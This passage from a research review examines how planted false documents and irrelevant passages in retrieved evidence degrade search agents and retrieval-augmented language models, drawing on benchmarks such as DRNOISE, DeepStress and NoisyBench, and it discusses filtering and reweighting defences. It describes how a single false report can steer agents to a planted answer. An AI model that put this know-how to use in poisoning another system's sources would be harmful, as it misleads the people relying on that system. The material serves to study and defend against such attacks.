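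An agent can also accept the forum post and stop searching, or continue and collect more noise. *DRNOISE* tests how agents behave when the truth is available but takes work to establish.

### One false document among the true records

*DRNOISE* has 100 tasks of ten types, such as choosing a supplier, ranking three candidates or adding up costs. For each task, the researchers wrote two chains of business records. Either chain is enough to work out the right answer, but no single record states it. The 1,650 records sit among the documents of an existing test collection. The noisy condition adds one article or report that states a wrong answer outright.

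In the supplier task described earlier, the right answer is Brindle Components, which held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. To establish this by the first chain, an agent has to:

1. find the vendor directory, which gives Brindle the code V-73 and its rival Orison Fabrication the code V-18;
2. look up which vendor codes had a valid certificate on that date;
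3. find out which March shipments belonged to each vendor;
4. compare each shipment's scheduled arrival with its actual one.

The second chain leads to Brindle through payment accounts and gate records, but the false trade review names Orison. A single expired certificate or late delivery in Orison's records would refute the review, so rejecting the false answer can take less evidence than finding the true one.

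The agents could search up to 100 times per task, and each search returned extracts from five documents. Four of the five models solved between 82 and 96 percent of the tasks in the clean condition. The false document lowered their accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points, and they adopted the false answer 73 to 98 percent of the time.

Ten of the tasks have yes-or-no answers, so any wrong answer to them matches the planted one, but these tasks don't explain the high adoption rates. In the GPT-5.4 run that the researchers examined most closely, adoption was 84 percent overall and at least 87 percent on the other 90 tasks.

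The loss also occurs with other agent programs and search methods. In a different program, MiroFlow, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70 percent in the clean condition to 22 percent in the noisy one. With BM25 in place of an embedding model, it solved only 23 tasks in the clean condition, and it gave the planted answer to all 23 in the noisy one.

### Stopping too early and ignoring a refutation

In the run the researchers examined, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks in the clean condition and 12 in the noisy one. In every noisy task, it retrieved the false document and at least one true record. But it searched less, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1, far below its limit of 100. The number of tasks in which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45 to 16.

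*DRNOISE* separates two ways in which an agent can end up with the false answer. The chance of a false answer is

(1 − *r*) × *a* + *r* × *b*

where *r* is the chance that the agent finds evidence refuting the false claim before it stops. The term *a* is the chance that it gives the false answer without having found such evidence, and *b* is the chance that it does so after finding it.

Suppose an agent needs five searches to refute a false answer and has a 20 percent chance of stopping before each one. The probability that it completes all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If it always gives the false answer when it stops early and never gives it after completing the refutation, it is wrong about 67 percent of the time. Allowing more searches doesn't help, because the agent fails by stopping early.

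One experiment suggests that early stopping is the main problem. The researchers put all of each task's records in the prompt so that GPT-5.4 didn't have to search. It then solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it, giving the planted answer in only 8. When it had to search, it had switched from the right answer to the planted one on 68 tasks. It must have solved at least 59 of those 68 when it had all the records, so it could work out those answers despite the false document.

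However, the search results suggest that *b* is much higher than 8 percent when an agent has to find the records itself. GPT-5.4 retrieved a complete chain in only 16 noisy tasks. These included 10 of the 68 tasks on which it switched to the planted answer, so it gave the false answer in at least 10 of the 16. The comparison is rough, because 16 tasks is a small number and an extract may have omitted the line that mattered. An agent also gets its records a few at a time among unrelated documents, which may make them harder to put together.

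A model can also have enough evidence without retrieving a complete chain. In the clean condition, GPT-5.4 solved at least 36 tasks without one. It may have combined parts of both chains or guessed among a few candidates.

The researchers also read three failed runs closely and found both problems. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find a code name. It stopped after two searches and answered Silver Larch, the planted answer, although the records it had seen still fit both that name and the right one, Blue Heron. In the clean condition, it had searched four times and answered correctly.

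In another supplier task, the false document named Rook Machining. By the seventh search, GPT-5.4 had retrieved records showing that a Rook shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06, and that Palisade Coatings met every requirement. The ninth search returned the late delivery again, but GPT-5.4 still answered Rook Machining. In the clean condition, it had needed only five searches to get the right answer.

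In the third run, the question required a branch whose storage battery was online, but GPT-5.4 named a branch even though it had retrieved a record listing that branch's battery as under maintenance. More searching might have corrected the Silver Larch answer, but in the other two runs the model already had the evidence against its answer. The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how common each problem is.

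### Who makes the false claim

An agent could protect itself by giving less weight to unreliable sources. To test this, the researchers presented the same false answer to GPT-5.4 in three forms:

| Form of the false document | False-answer adoption (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous forum post | 54 | 35 |
| Trade review | 84 | 12 |
| Official audit report | 83 | 12 |

GPT-5.4 retrieved the false document in at least 94 of 100 tasks whatever form the document took, so the differences between forms don't come from how often the model retrieved it. The forum post did less damage, but its claim was also hedged, so either the source or the wording could explain the difference. GPT-5.4 still accepted the anonymous post's hedged claim on more than half of the tasks it had solved without the post. The audit report was no more persuasive than the trade review, so a false document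 doesn't need official authority to mislead.

### How far the result applies

*DRNOISE* is a hard case by design, because its documents always state the false answer directly and leave the true one to be inferred. In an ordinary collection, a document that states the answer outright is usually right, so an agent can save time by trusting it. Hillford's council, for example, publishes the closing time of its recycling centre in a sentence. To turn that question into a *DRNOISE* task, someone would have to delete the sentence, leave only staff rotas and gate logs from which a reader could work out the time, and add the forum post. An auditor may face a task like that, but a resident looking up the closing time almost never will.

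The researchers tested how much this imbalance matters by replacing one chain of records with a report that states the right answer directly. GPT-5.4's accuracy in the noisy condition rose from 12 to 63 percent, and its false-answer adoption fell from 84 to 36 percent. So much of the loss depends on the truth being harder to find than the falsehood. But 36 percent is still high, because a model that picked at random between the two direct statements would adopt the false one half the time, and GPT-5.4 could also have used the remaining chain of records to tell which statement was right.

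Like RAGStress and *ClashEval*, *DRNOISE* also can't show how often a system will meet a false answer in real use.

### Tools, long reasoning and attention

NoisyBench provides a different kind of evidence that agents remain vulnerable to noise. Lee and colleagues found that tools, including a search function and a calculator, helped reasoning models on clean inputs but hurt them on noisy ones.

Lee and colleagues suggest that agents trust whatever text they are given, carry mistaken ideas from one step to the next, and call tools on the basis of contaminated text. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't test them separately. NoisyBench also puts its noise in the prompt, so an agent has the distracting text before its first search. The result may therefore apply more to agents that start from a cluttered conversation than to those whose searches return bad results.

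They also report that accuracy falls as reasoning grows longer. They sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by cosine similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning was not simply a response to more text.

Lee and colleagues conclude that more computation leads to worse performance under noise, but they show only a correlation. Distractors that closely resemble the question could both prolong the reasoning and cause the errors, in which case stopping sooner would probably not help. The groups also mix different kinds of distractor, and the group most similar to the question probably contains mostly hard negatives. To find out whether longer reasoning itself does harm, researchers would have to keep the question and the distractors the same and change only how long the model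 reasons.

The finding on attention has a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant details added, such as the probability that a cat and a dog have certain weights. The model paid more attention to these details when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This fits the earlier account that hard negatives draw attention away from the gold passage. But the model may have attended to the details more because it was already failing to solve the problem, and one small model's performance on arithmetic is weak evidence about how larger models use search results.

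In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave o4-mini, a proprietary reasoning model, access to search and ran it at three levels of reasoning effort. Half of their 1,188 questions were unanswerable because they asked about the unknown, left out necessary details or assumed something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?").

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions (%) | Computing cost per correct response |
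|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.1 | 46.6 | 517 |
| Medium | 74.3 | 46.2 | 1,003 |
| High | 74.6 | 45.4 | 1,492 |

The cost combines the text that the model reads and writes with the number of searches, measured in output-token equivalents. It nearly tripled from low to high reasoning effort, while accuracy and abstention hardly changed. The small differences in the scores could be due to chance, since Xie and colleagues' main results for the same model differ from all three rows by more than the rows differ from each other. The documents came from an ordinary search of Wikipedia, with no planted falsehoods, so the test can't show whether more reasoning would help against a misleading passage.

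### What further searches add

Xie and colleagues found that search raised average accuracy on answerable questions across nine models from 55.5 to 68.8 percent. Correct abstention fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent, but a single small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that fall. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7 to 50.2 percent.

When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit in steps from 0 to 19, accuracy rose most with the first search and levelled off at about seven. But the model got worse at abstaining as the limit rose. An agent that keeps searching on an unanswerable question, such as how many eggs a tiger lays, has more chances to find a passage that seems to answer it.

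Other studies of agents also find that later searches add little. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026), the number of new facts per search fell quickly over the first three searches and was close to zero after 16. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that between 77 and 94 percent of search episodes added no new evidence. It attributes the long unproductive stretches to queries that could not find the missing evidence however often the agent tried. Allowing more searches won't help in these cases unless the agent writes better queries.

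*SciExplore* (2026), by contrast, seems to support repeated searching, since systems that searched more did better on its scientific tasks. Deep-research systems, which are built for long investigations, beat models such as GPT-5.1-search, which averaged fewer than two searches per question. The comparison suggests that one or two searches are too few for scientific questions, but the systems differ in much more than the number of searches, so it doesn't show that the weaker ones would catch up if they searched more. *SciExplore* also didn't vary the amount of noise.

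### When extra effort keeps false answers out

The best evidence that effort can protect an answer comes from Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*. They replaced the search engine with a language model that writes one new document for each query, so they could control how many documents were false. They tested 12 systems on 400 questions, with a limit of 100 searches per question. Six systems were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, each at three levels of effort.

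The table compares results when all documents were meant to be true with results when each document had a 50 percent chance of being false. "No answer" includes abstentions, runs that reached the search limit and runs that ended without a properly marked answer. Search-R1 is a small open-weight agent.

| System and effort | Right (%), all true to half false | Wrong (%), all true to half false | No answer (%), all true to half false |
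|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low | 71.0 to 55.0 | 15.0 to 18.8 | 14.0 to 26.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium | 81.0 to 68.2 | 12.0 to 17.5 | 7.0 to 14.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, high | 63.2 to 40.8 | 3.8 to 4.8 | 33.0 to 54.5 |
| GPT-5-nano, low | 72.8 to 54.5 | 19.5 to 28.5 | 7.8 to 17.0 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium | 82.8 to 66.5 | 13.8 to 22.0 | 3.5 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5-nano, high | 79.0 to 67.0 | 12.2 to 14.2 | 8.8 to 18.7 |
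| Search-R1 | 80.2 to 51.0 | 19.5 to 49.0 | 0.2 to 0.0 |

At high reasoning effort, the false documents raised the share of wrong answers by only 1 percentage point for GPT-5-mini and 2 for GPT-5-nano. Search-R1 was as accurate as the GPT models when the documents were true, but when half of them were false, it answered almost half of the questions wrong and never abstained.

At high effort, GPT-5-mini lost 22.4 points of accuracy, more than at low or medium effort, because it reached the search limit in 53 percent of runs. When it did answer, it was right 89 percent of the time, so the drop reflects missing answers more than wrong ones. Whether this result is acceptable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

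The conditions in *DeepStress* favored repeated searching more than those in *DRNOISE* did. The true documents drew on the same evidence, while the false ones were written separately and didn't have to agree with each other, so an agent that searched several times could notice which claims recurred. True documents also stated facts directly, and some of the false ones were absurd, such as one that described Debussy, who helped create musical impressionism, as a 17th-century Baroque composer.

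Half of the questions came from HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions that models can often answer from memory. GPT-5-mini answered between 61 and 69 percent of these without any documents. At medium reasoning effort, it still got 60 percent right when every document was false. On the other half, which models could almost never answer from memory, accuracy was close to zero when every document was false. Memory therefore accounts for some of the resistance to false documents, and an agent working with a firm's private records couldn't rely on memory.

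These results don't show whether the reasoning or the searching made the difference, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano did more of both at high effort. Rousseau and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects by preventing DR-Tulu, an open-weight agent, from writing out its reasoning. With half of the documents false, DR-Tulu was right 43.9 percent of the time with reasoning and 39.8 percent without it, a difference within the margin of error. The share of wrong answers also hardly changed.

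Reasoning had a much larger effect when every document was irrelevant. It cut DR-Tulu's wrong answers from 74 percent of runs to 34 percent, but the model was right only about 12 percent of the time either way. Most of the remaining runs with reasoning ended without a properly marked answer or reached the search limit. This result comes from one model, which was trained to reason, so switching reasoning off may have disrupted it in other ways.

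False documents also affected how long agents searched, but not always in the same direction. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 searched less once a document offered a complete answer. In *DeepStress*, the GPT models generally searched more as the documents got worse, especially at high effort. A likely reason is that a single plausible answer seems to settle the question, while documents that don't address it or contradict each other leave it open.

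Caution can also lead an agent to reject good evidence. In another test, Rousseau and colleagues kept the documents true and relevant but made them look like clickbait from disreputable websites. Search-R1's accuracy stayed between 78 and 80 percent. GPT-5-mini at high effort kept looking for better sources, and the share of its runs that reached the search limit rose from 32 to 63 percent.

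## Whether open-weight models lose more than proprietary ones

On general tests without added noise, the best open-weight models are a few months behind the best proprietary ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark scores into a single capability index. Since January 2026, the leading open-weight models have trailed on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier put the lag at three months and about 7 points, and its publication *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

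The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives newer figures of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model for cyber capabilities. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number doesn't show which capabilities it compares. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones.

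None of these figures measures how much accuracy a model loses when the evidence is noisy. Four studies have tested both kinds of model with noisy evidence, and their results differ. Small open-weight models usually lose more accuracy than proprietary ones. Large open-weight models have lost more in some tests, less in others and about the same in one.

### Pairs with similar clean scores

A model that scores higher on clean evidence has more accuracy to lose, so the fairest comparison is between models with similar clean scores. The four studies are *DRNOISE*, RAGStress, NoisyBench and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Caldas and de Souza, 2025). The last tested 13 models on 300 news questions from the RGB benchmark, raising the share of noisy documents in steps from zero to 80 percent.

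The table pairs open-weight and proprietary models from the same study. The NoisyBench scores are ordinary averages over its three document datasets.

| Study and noise | Open-weight model, clean to noisy (%) | Drop (points) | Proprietary model, clean to noisy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DRNOISE*, one false document | MiMo v2.5, 82.0 to 1.0 | 81.0 | GPT-5.4, 81.7 to 15.7 | 66.0 |
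| *DRNOISE*, one false document | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 88.7 to 1.0 | 87.7 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 96.3 to 26.0 | 70.3 |
| Yang and colleagues, false answers | Qwen3-32B, 100.0 to 29.9 | 70.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, 99.7 to 74.7 | 25.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, contradictions | DeepSeek R1, 99.9 to 65.0 | 34.9 | Claude Sonnet 4, 99.4 to 51.0 | 48.4 |
| Lee and colleagues, hard negatives | gpt-oss-120b, 74.1 to 58.1 | 16.0 | Gemini-2.5-Flash, 74.5 to 45.2 | 29.2 |
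| Lee and colleagues, hard negatives | DeepSeek-R1-0528, 70.1 to 57.3 | 12.8 | Gemini-2.5-Pro, 79.0 to 44.8 | 34.2 |
| Caldas and de Souza, 80 percent noise | Llama 3.1 70B, 95.3 to 80.4 | 14.9 | GPT-4o, 95.8 to 81.5 | 14.3 |
| Caldas and de Souza, 80 percent noise | Nous Hermes 3 70B, 96.5 to 77.9 | 18.6 | GPT-4o Mini, 96.5 to 77.8 | 18.7 |

*DRNOISE* gives the clearest evidence that open-weight models lose more. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 solved almost the same share of tasks in the clean condition, but MiMo adopted the false answer on 96.3 percent of the tasks it had solved, compared with 80.4 percent for GPT-5.4. Results varied too little across each model's three runs to explain the difference.

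The proprietary models' advantage came from only some task types. In one run of each model, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 29 noisy tasks, 14 of which were rankings or searches for the one candidate that met every condition. GPT-5.4 solved 12, of which 9 were rankings or yes-or-no questions. None of the four models solved any noisy tasks in three of the ten task types, including adding up costs.

In RAGStress, the result depends on which models are compared. All five had nearly the same clean score, so any of the three open-weight models can reasonably be paired with either proprietary one. With false answers, the open-weight model lost more in all six pairs, but DeepSeek R1 lost only 2.3 points more than Claude Sonnet 4, which could be due to chance. With contradictions, the open-weight model lost more in every pair except the one in the table.

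Much of this pattern comes from one strong proprietary model, Claude Opus 4.6. The two Claude models differed by 22 points with false answers and 38 points with contradictions, much more than Claude Sonnet 4 differed from the open-weight DeepSeek R1. When the search could return any version of an article, DeepSeek R1 lost about half as much accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4.

### A doubtful advantage for large open-weight models

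NoisyBench seems to show the opposite, with large open-weight models losing on average at most about half as much accuracy as proprietary ones. But the results differ greatly across the three datasets. This table shows the drop in points that hard negatives caused on each.

| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.6 | 51.0 | 49.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 5.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 |
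| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 19.0 | 6.7 | 12.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.8 | 4.6 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12.9 | 37.0 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.1 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.9 | 47.0 | 51.9 |

The two proprietary models lost the least accuracy on SealQA, whose hard negatives resemble ordinary web pages. The large open-weight models' advantage comes entirely from the other two datasets, and the scores on one of them, MultihopRAG, look odd. With hard negatives on that dataset, five models scored between 26 and 33 percent, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 63.3 percent and gpt-oss-120b scored 72.4 percent.

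These two models were also the only ones that Lee and colleagues ran through Together AI, an outside hosting company. They ran the Gemini models on Google's own service and the rest on their own hardware. Qwen3-30B-A3B has two conflicting scores on this test, 28.0 and 61.0, which put it in both the low group and the high one. The runs may have used different inputs; for example, some may have lacked the gold passages. If so, the advantage for the large open-weight models may have nothing to do with the models themselves.

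The order reversed with random documents. Averaged over the three datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 1.9 points, gpt-oss-120b lost 7.0 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost 16.4. On MultihopRAG, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored lower with random documents than with hard negatives, which is another reason to doubt the scores.

### Thirteen models on news questions

Caldas and de Souza found that the best open-weight and proprietary models lost about the same amount of accuracy. One advantage of their test over the others is that it includes open-weight models of several sizes. Six of these have between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters and write their own answers, as the proprietary models do. The other four are small and can only copy text from the documents.

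The two 70-billion-parameter models lost 15 and 19 points, while the four smaller models that write answers lost between 22 and 33. But size didn't fully determine the loss. Nous Hermes 2, with 7 billion parameters, lost 21.6 points, while GPT4All, with 13 billion, lost 28.7.

Caldas and de Souza describe proprietary models as the most resilient group, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older proprietary model, lost 42.8 points, more than any other model in the study. The average drop was about 25 points for both the three proprietary models and the six open-weight models that write answers. Excluding GPT-3.5 Turbo would reduce the proprietary average to about 16.5 points, so the comparison depends on one model in a group of three.

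The size of these losses is also uncertain. At 80 percent noise, only one document in five supports the answer, and the team limited the combined documents to 1,500 tokens because some of the models couldn't process more. The limit may have cut off the useful document in some cases. GPT-4o-mini lost 18.7 points in this study, but Amamou and colleagues found no decline for it on the same benchmark. Since one model's results can differ this much between set-ups, small differences between models from separate studies mean very little.

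### Other differences between the two groups

Releasing a model's parameters has no direct effect on how the model processes a passage. If open-weight models lose more accuracy, the cause must be something that tends to accompany open weights, such as size, age or training. The four studies don't separate these causes.

Organisations often choose open-weight models because they can run them on modest hardware, so many tests include small ones. Lee and colleagues compared six sizes within one family, Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally resisted noise better. The biggest improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did almost equally well. In RAGStress, though, when the models were given false answers, Qwen3-32B scored only 2.7 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, which is a quarter of its size and from another family.

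Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, while DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 all came out in the first half of 2025. Any difference between Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B may therefore reflect release date as well as whether the weights are open. DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were released closer together, and neither was consistently better than the other across the kinds of noise.

DeepSeek R1 learned to write out long reasoning before it answers and Llama 3.1 8B didn't, which could explain why DeepSeek R1 did so much better with contradictions. But reasoning alone evidently doesn't make a model robust. Every model in NoisyBench reasons before it answers, and their average drops on the document datasets still ranged from 13 to 41 points.

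A proprietary model's developer controls how it runs, whereas many companies may run an open-weight model, with different settings. *How far behind are open models* warns that poor hosting may exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of model. In RAGStress, the two Claude models ran through a service that combined searching and answering, while Qwen3-32B received its passages in a separate step. Yang and colleagues therefore advise treating the results as differences between whole systems, not only between models.

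Both proprietary models in RAGStress come from Anthropic, both in NoisyBench from Google, and all three in the news study from OpenAI. Only *DRNOISE* includes proprietary models from two companies, one from each. A result for "proprietary models" in the other three studies may reflect one company's training methods.

Qwen3-32B's accuracy drop in *DRNOISE* was small, from 13.0 to 5.7 percent, because it had little accuracy to lose. Relative drops don't solve this problem. Qwen3-32B lost 56 percent of its clean accuracy and GPT-5.4 lost 81 percent, but the few tasks that a weak model can solve may be unusually easy or include lucky guesses. A proper comparison would use only the tasks that both models solved in the clean condition.

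### Why clean and closed-book scores are poor guides

The matched pairs show that clean scores don't predict how well a model copes with noise, so an organisation choosing a model can't use them in place of testing on bad documents. GPT-5.4 and MiMo v2.5 were 0.3 points apart on clean evidence but almost 15 apart on noisy evidence. In RAGStress, Qwen3-32B had a perfect clean score and then lost 70 points when the documents gave false answers.

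This is because a clean test contains no documents that a model should doubt. If Hillford's chatbot receives only the page with the right closing time, a model that copies whatever it reads will do as well as one that checks the date and source. Their answers will differ only when the retrieved evidence includes the forum post.

A model that can answer a question correctly from memory may still repeat a false answer from the retrieved documents, so high closed-book accuracy does not ensure a small loss. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's closed-book accuracy was 4.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, but it lost 45 points more when the documents gave false answers.

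Dividing a model's accuracy when given a false article by its closed-book accuracy roughly separates the two abilities. If a model could be right only by rejecting the false article and relying on memory, this ratio would be the share of known answers that it kept.

| Model | Closed-book accuracy (%) | Accuracy with false answers (%) | Second score as a share of the first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 74.7 | 95 |
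| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 50.4 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 27.2 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 52.2 | 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 29.9 | 36 |

By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B kept its correct answers about as often as Claude Sonnet 4. Llama's accuracy when given false answers was low mainly because it got few questions right without them. Qwen3-32B got most questions right without them but usually changed its correct answers when given false ones. The shares are only estimates, especially for Llama, because random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

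Closed-book accuracy is somewhat informative, since the model that scored lowest on it also scored lowest with false answers. But among the other four, the two with the highest closed-book accuracy did worse with false answers than Claude Opus 4.6, and five models are too few to establish a general rule. Yang and colleagues call the finding illustrative.

### Small models with the answer in the passage

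Some small models may have trouble using retrieved evidence even without noise. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested open-weight models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia. For the four models with up to 7 billion parameters, Pandey placed a passage containing the answer at the top of the search results and scored the questions each model could answer from memory separately from those it couldn't.

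The 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered only 14.6 percent of the questions that it couldn't answer from memory. It also got 41.6 percent of the questions it had answered from memory wrong once it had the passage. It knew 18.5 percent of the answers to begin with, so the overall change in accuracy was

0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 ≈ 4.2 points

When the results of an ordinary search replace the chosen passage, the same calculation gives a loss of 3 points. The smaller models lost less overall with an ordinary search, between 1.3 and 1.9 points, because they knew fewer answers to begin with. But they made even less use of the chosen passage, answering at most 12.8 percent of the questions they couldn't answer from memory. Pandey concludes that a better search would help models of this size little unless they also become better at using what it finds.

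These results are hard to reconcile with the other studies. With clean articles, Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.6 percent of the RAGStress questions correctly, and even Gemma-7B got 98 percent of the multiple-choice questions in DisastQA right. Those tests are easier because the model only has to pick a letter. But Llama 3 8B had to write its own answers in the news study and still got 93.3 percent right when every document was relevant.

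Pandey's method probably exaggerates the problem. The software chose one passage for each question by looking for the words of the answer, whether or not the passage supported that answer. For example, a passage that mentions Denmark in passing doesn't show which country a peninsula belongs to. Half of the questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer often depends on facts from two articles. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer in almost a quarter of its failures, which may have been the right response to some of these passages.

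The scoring also required an answer to match the reference almost exactly, so the reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as a failure. Accepting partial matches and longer correct answers would raise Qwen2.5-7B's score from 14.6 to about 21 percent. The four models ran compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which may have made them less accurate.

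Pandey ran Llama 3.1 8B uncompressed but tested it only with ordinary search results. On 200 questions, its accuracy fell from 24.0 percent without documents to between 16.5 and 17.5 percent with them. The collection held only about 2 percent of Wikipedia, so the search usually missed the answer. The drop still shows that unhelpful passages displaced some correct answers, which fits the evidence from other small and older models. Since Pandey tested no proprietary models, the study is better evidence about model size than about open weights.

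### The newest models

None of the four studies that compare the two groups tests Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, or the proprietary GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Sourati and colleagues did test GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on long PDF files, and both lost only a few points when they received the whole document instead of the gold pages. But the extra pages came from the same document and weren't planted falsehoods, so the result is weak evidence of how these models would handle a page that states a wrong answer.

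## How far filtering, training and checking restore accuracy

Researchers have developed methods to restore accuracy at every stage of the process, from choosing passages to deciding whether to answer. Several of these methods help when the retrieved text is irrelevant. They help much less when a passage states a false answer, unless the developer has prepared the model for that particular kind of falsehood.

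### Filtering passages before the model reads them

The most direct way to restore accuracy is to give the model fewer bad passages. In reranking, the system fetches more passages than it needs, and a second model reads each one together with the question and scores it. The system then passes only the few with the highest scores to the model that writes the answer.

*LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* argues that it is risky to rely on the answering model alone to ignore noise, and that the search should act as a "noise gate". This starts with the collection, where an operator can record who published each page and when, delete near-duplicates and track which version is current. Later filtering can't fully clean up a polluted collection. If Hillford's council takes down its 2023 notice, no search can return it. A reranker offers less protection, because the notice and the forum post with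 the false closing time both closely match the question.

The same paper shows how much filtering could help LLaMA-2-7B. With three gold passages in the prompt, cutting the noise passages from seven to two raised accuracy by almost 10 points. But the experimenters knew which passages were noise, while a real filter has to predict this and sometimes removes a gold passage.

A simple calculation shows how often it can afford to. Suppose a filter removes all the noise but also discards the gold passage for some questions, which the model must then answer from memory. Filtering raises accuracy only if the share of questions that lose their gold passage is below

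(clean accuracy − noisy accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − closed-book accuracy)

For LLaMA-2-7B with one gold passage among nine noise passages, the limit is about 85 percent, because noise had already cancelled most of the benefit of retrieval. For GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice questions in DisastQA, it is 45 percent. Suppose Hillford's chatbot can't answer any questions about the council from memory, and noise lowers its accuracy from 95 to 90 percent. The limit is then 5 ÷ 95, or about 5 percent. A strong model that works with private documents therefore gains little from a careless filter. In practice the limits are lower than these figures, because a real filter also lets some noise through.

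Tests of actual filters give mixed results. Xu and colleagues gained little by fetching 30 passages and keeping the best five. Lee and colleagues tried three methods of "context engineering", in which a language model refines the prompt or organises the material for the answering model. None noticeably improved robustness, and the methods sometimes discarded information the task required. Lee and colleagues point out that the model doing the cleaning is also vulnerable to noise.

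Fetching fewer passages involves the same trade-off. In *ReFilter*, Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026) found that as they increased the number of passages, the search kept finding more of the evidence, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

### Changing how the model weighs the passages

A gentler approach is to keep every passage but reduce the influence of the doubtful ones. In an ordinary system, the search engine's scores are lost when the software pastes the passages into the prompt. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDecoder*, feed those scores into the model's attention calculation, which becomes

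softmax(*S* × *QKᵀ* ÷ √*d*) *V*

Here *QKᵀ* measures how well each token matches the others, √*d* is a scaling constant, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. *V* holds the content that the model combines using those weights. The new term, *S*, equals 1 for the question and the instructions. For a document, it equals that document's score divided by the highest score in the set. If Hillford's recycling page scores 0.9 and the library page 0.6, their values of *S* are 1 and 0.67. The full version also adds, at half weight, a language model's rating of each passage and a prediction of how well the search has worked.

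Mo and colleagues say that when every document is irrelevant, the low scores lead the model to rely on its memory. The formula doesn't ensure this, because dividing by the highest score gives the highest-scoring document a value of 1 even when it is irrelevant.

Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, was fine-tuned to use the scores, and its training examples included weaker and irrelevant passages. The table gives average F1 (0 to 100) over five question sets.

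| Passages supplied | Ordinary model | Fine-tuned without scores | OpenDecoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten from the search | 17.4 | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| Top five, plus five weaker or irrelevant | 14.6 | 30.0 | 34.2 |
| Ten irrelevant | 5.6 | 22.8 | 27.7 |

OpenDecoder outperformed the model fine-tuned without scores by 4 to 5 points in every condition, including the one with no added noise. Replacing half of the passages didn't lower the accuracy of the model fine-tuned without scores, so there was no loss for OpenDecoder to reduce. When all ten passages were irrelevant, both fine-tuned models lost about 7 points. The method evidently improves answers in general, but this test gives little evidence that it reduces the accuracy lost to noise.

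None of the noise in the test was deliberately false. The forum post about the recycling centre would probably score high on relevance because it answers the resident's exact question. Mo and colleagues suggest that other scores, such as a source's reliability or authority, could replace relevance, but they didn't test any.

ReFilter filters individual tokens instead of whole documents and keeps the retrieved passages out of the prompt. A small separate model turns each retrieved token into a vector. A gate compares that vector with the answering model's current internal state and assigns it a weight between 0 and 1. The system adds up the weighted vectors and feeds the sum into the last layers of the answering model, whose own parameters stay fixed. During training, a penalty on open gates discourages the system from letting through unnecessary information.

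Chen and colleagues report that ReFilter had the highest average score with all four open-weight models they tested. With Qwen2.5-14B, it reached an average F1 of 37.1 on four general question sets, compared with 34.3 for standard retrieval. But for that result they trained the filter on examples from each question set, while standard retrieval had no training. When they trained the filter on general data instead, it scored 34.2, no better than standard retrieval. The filter trained on general data also gave no improvement with the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, but Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B still gained about 3 points.

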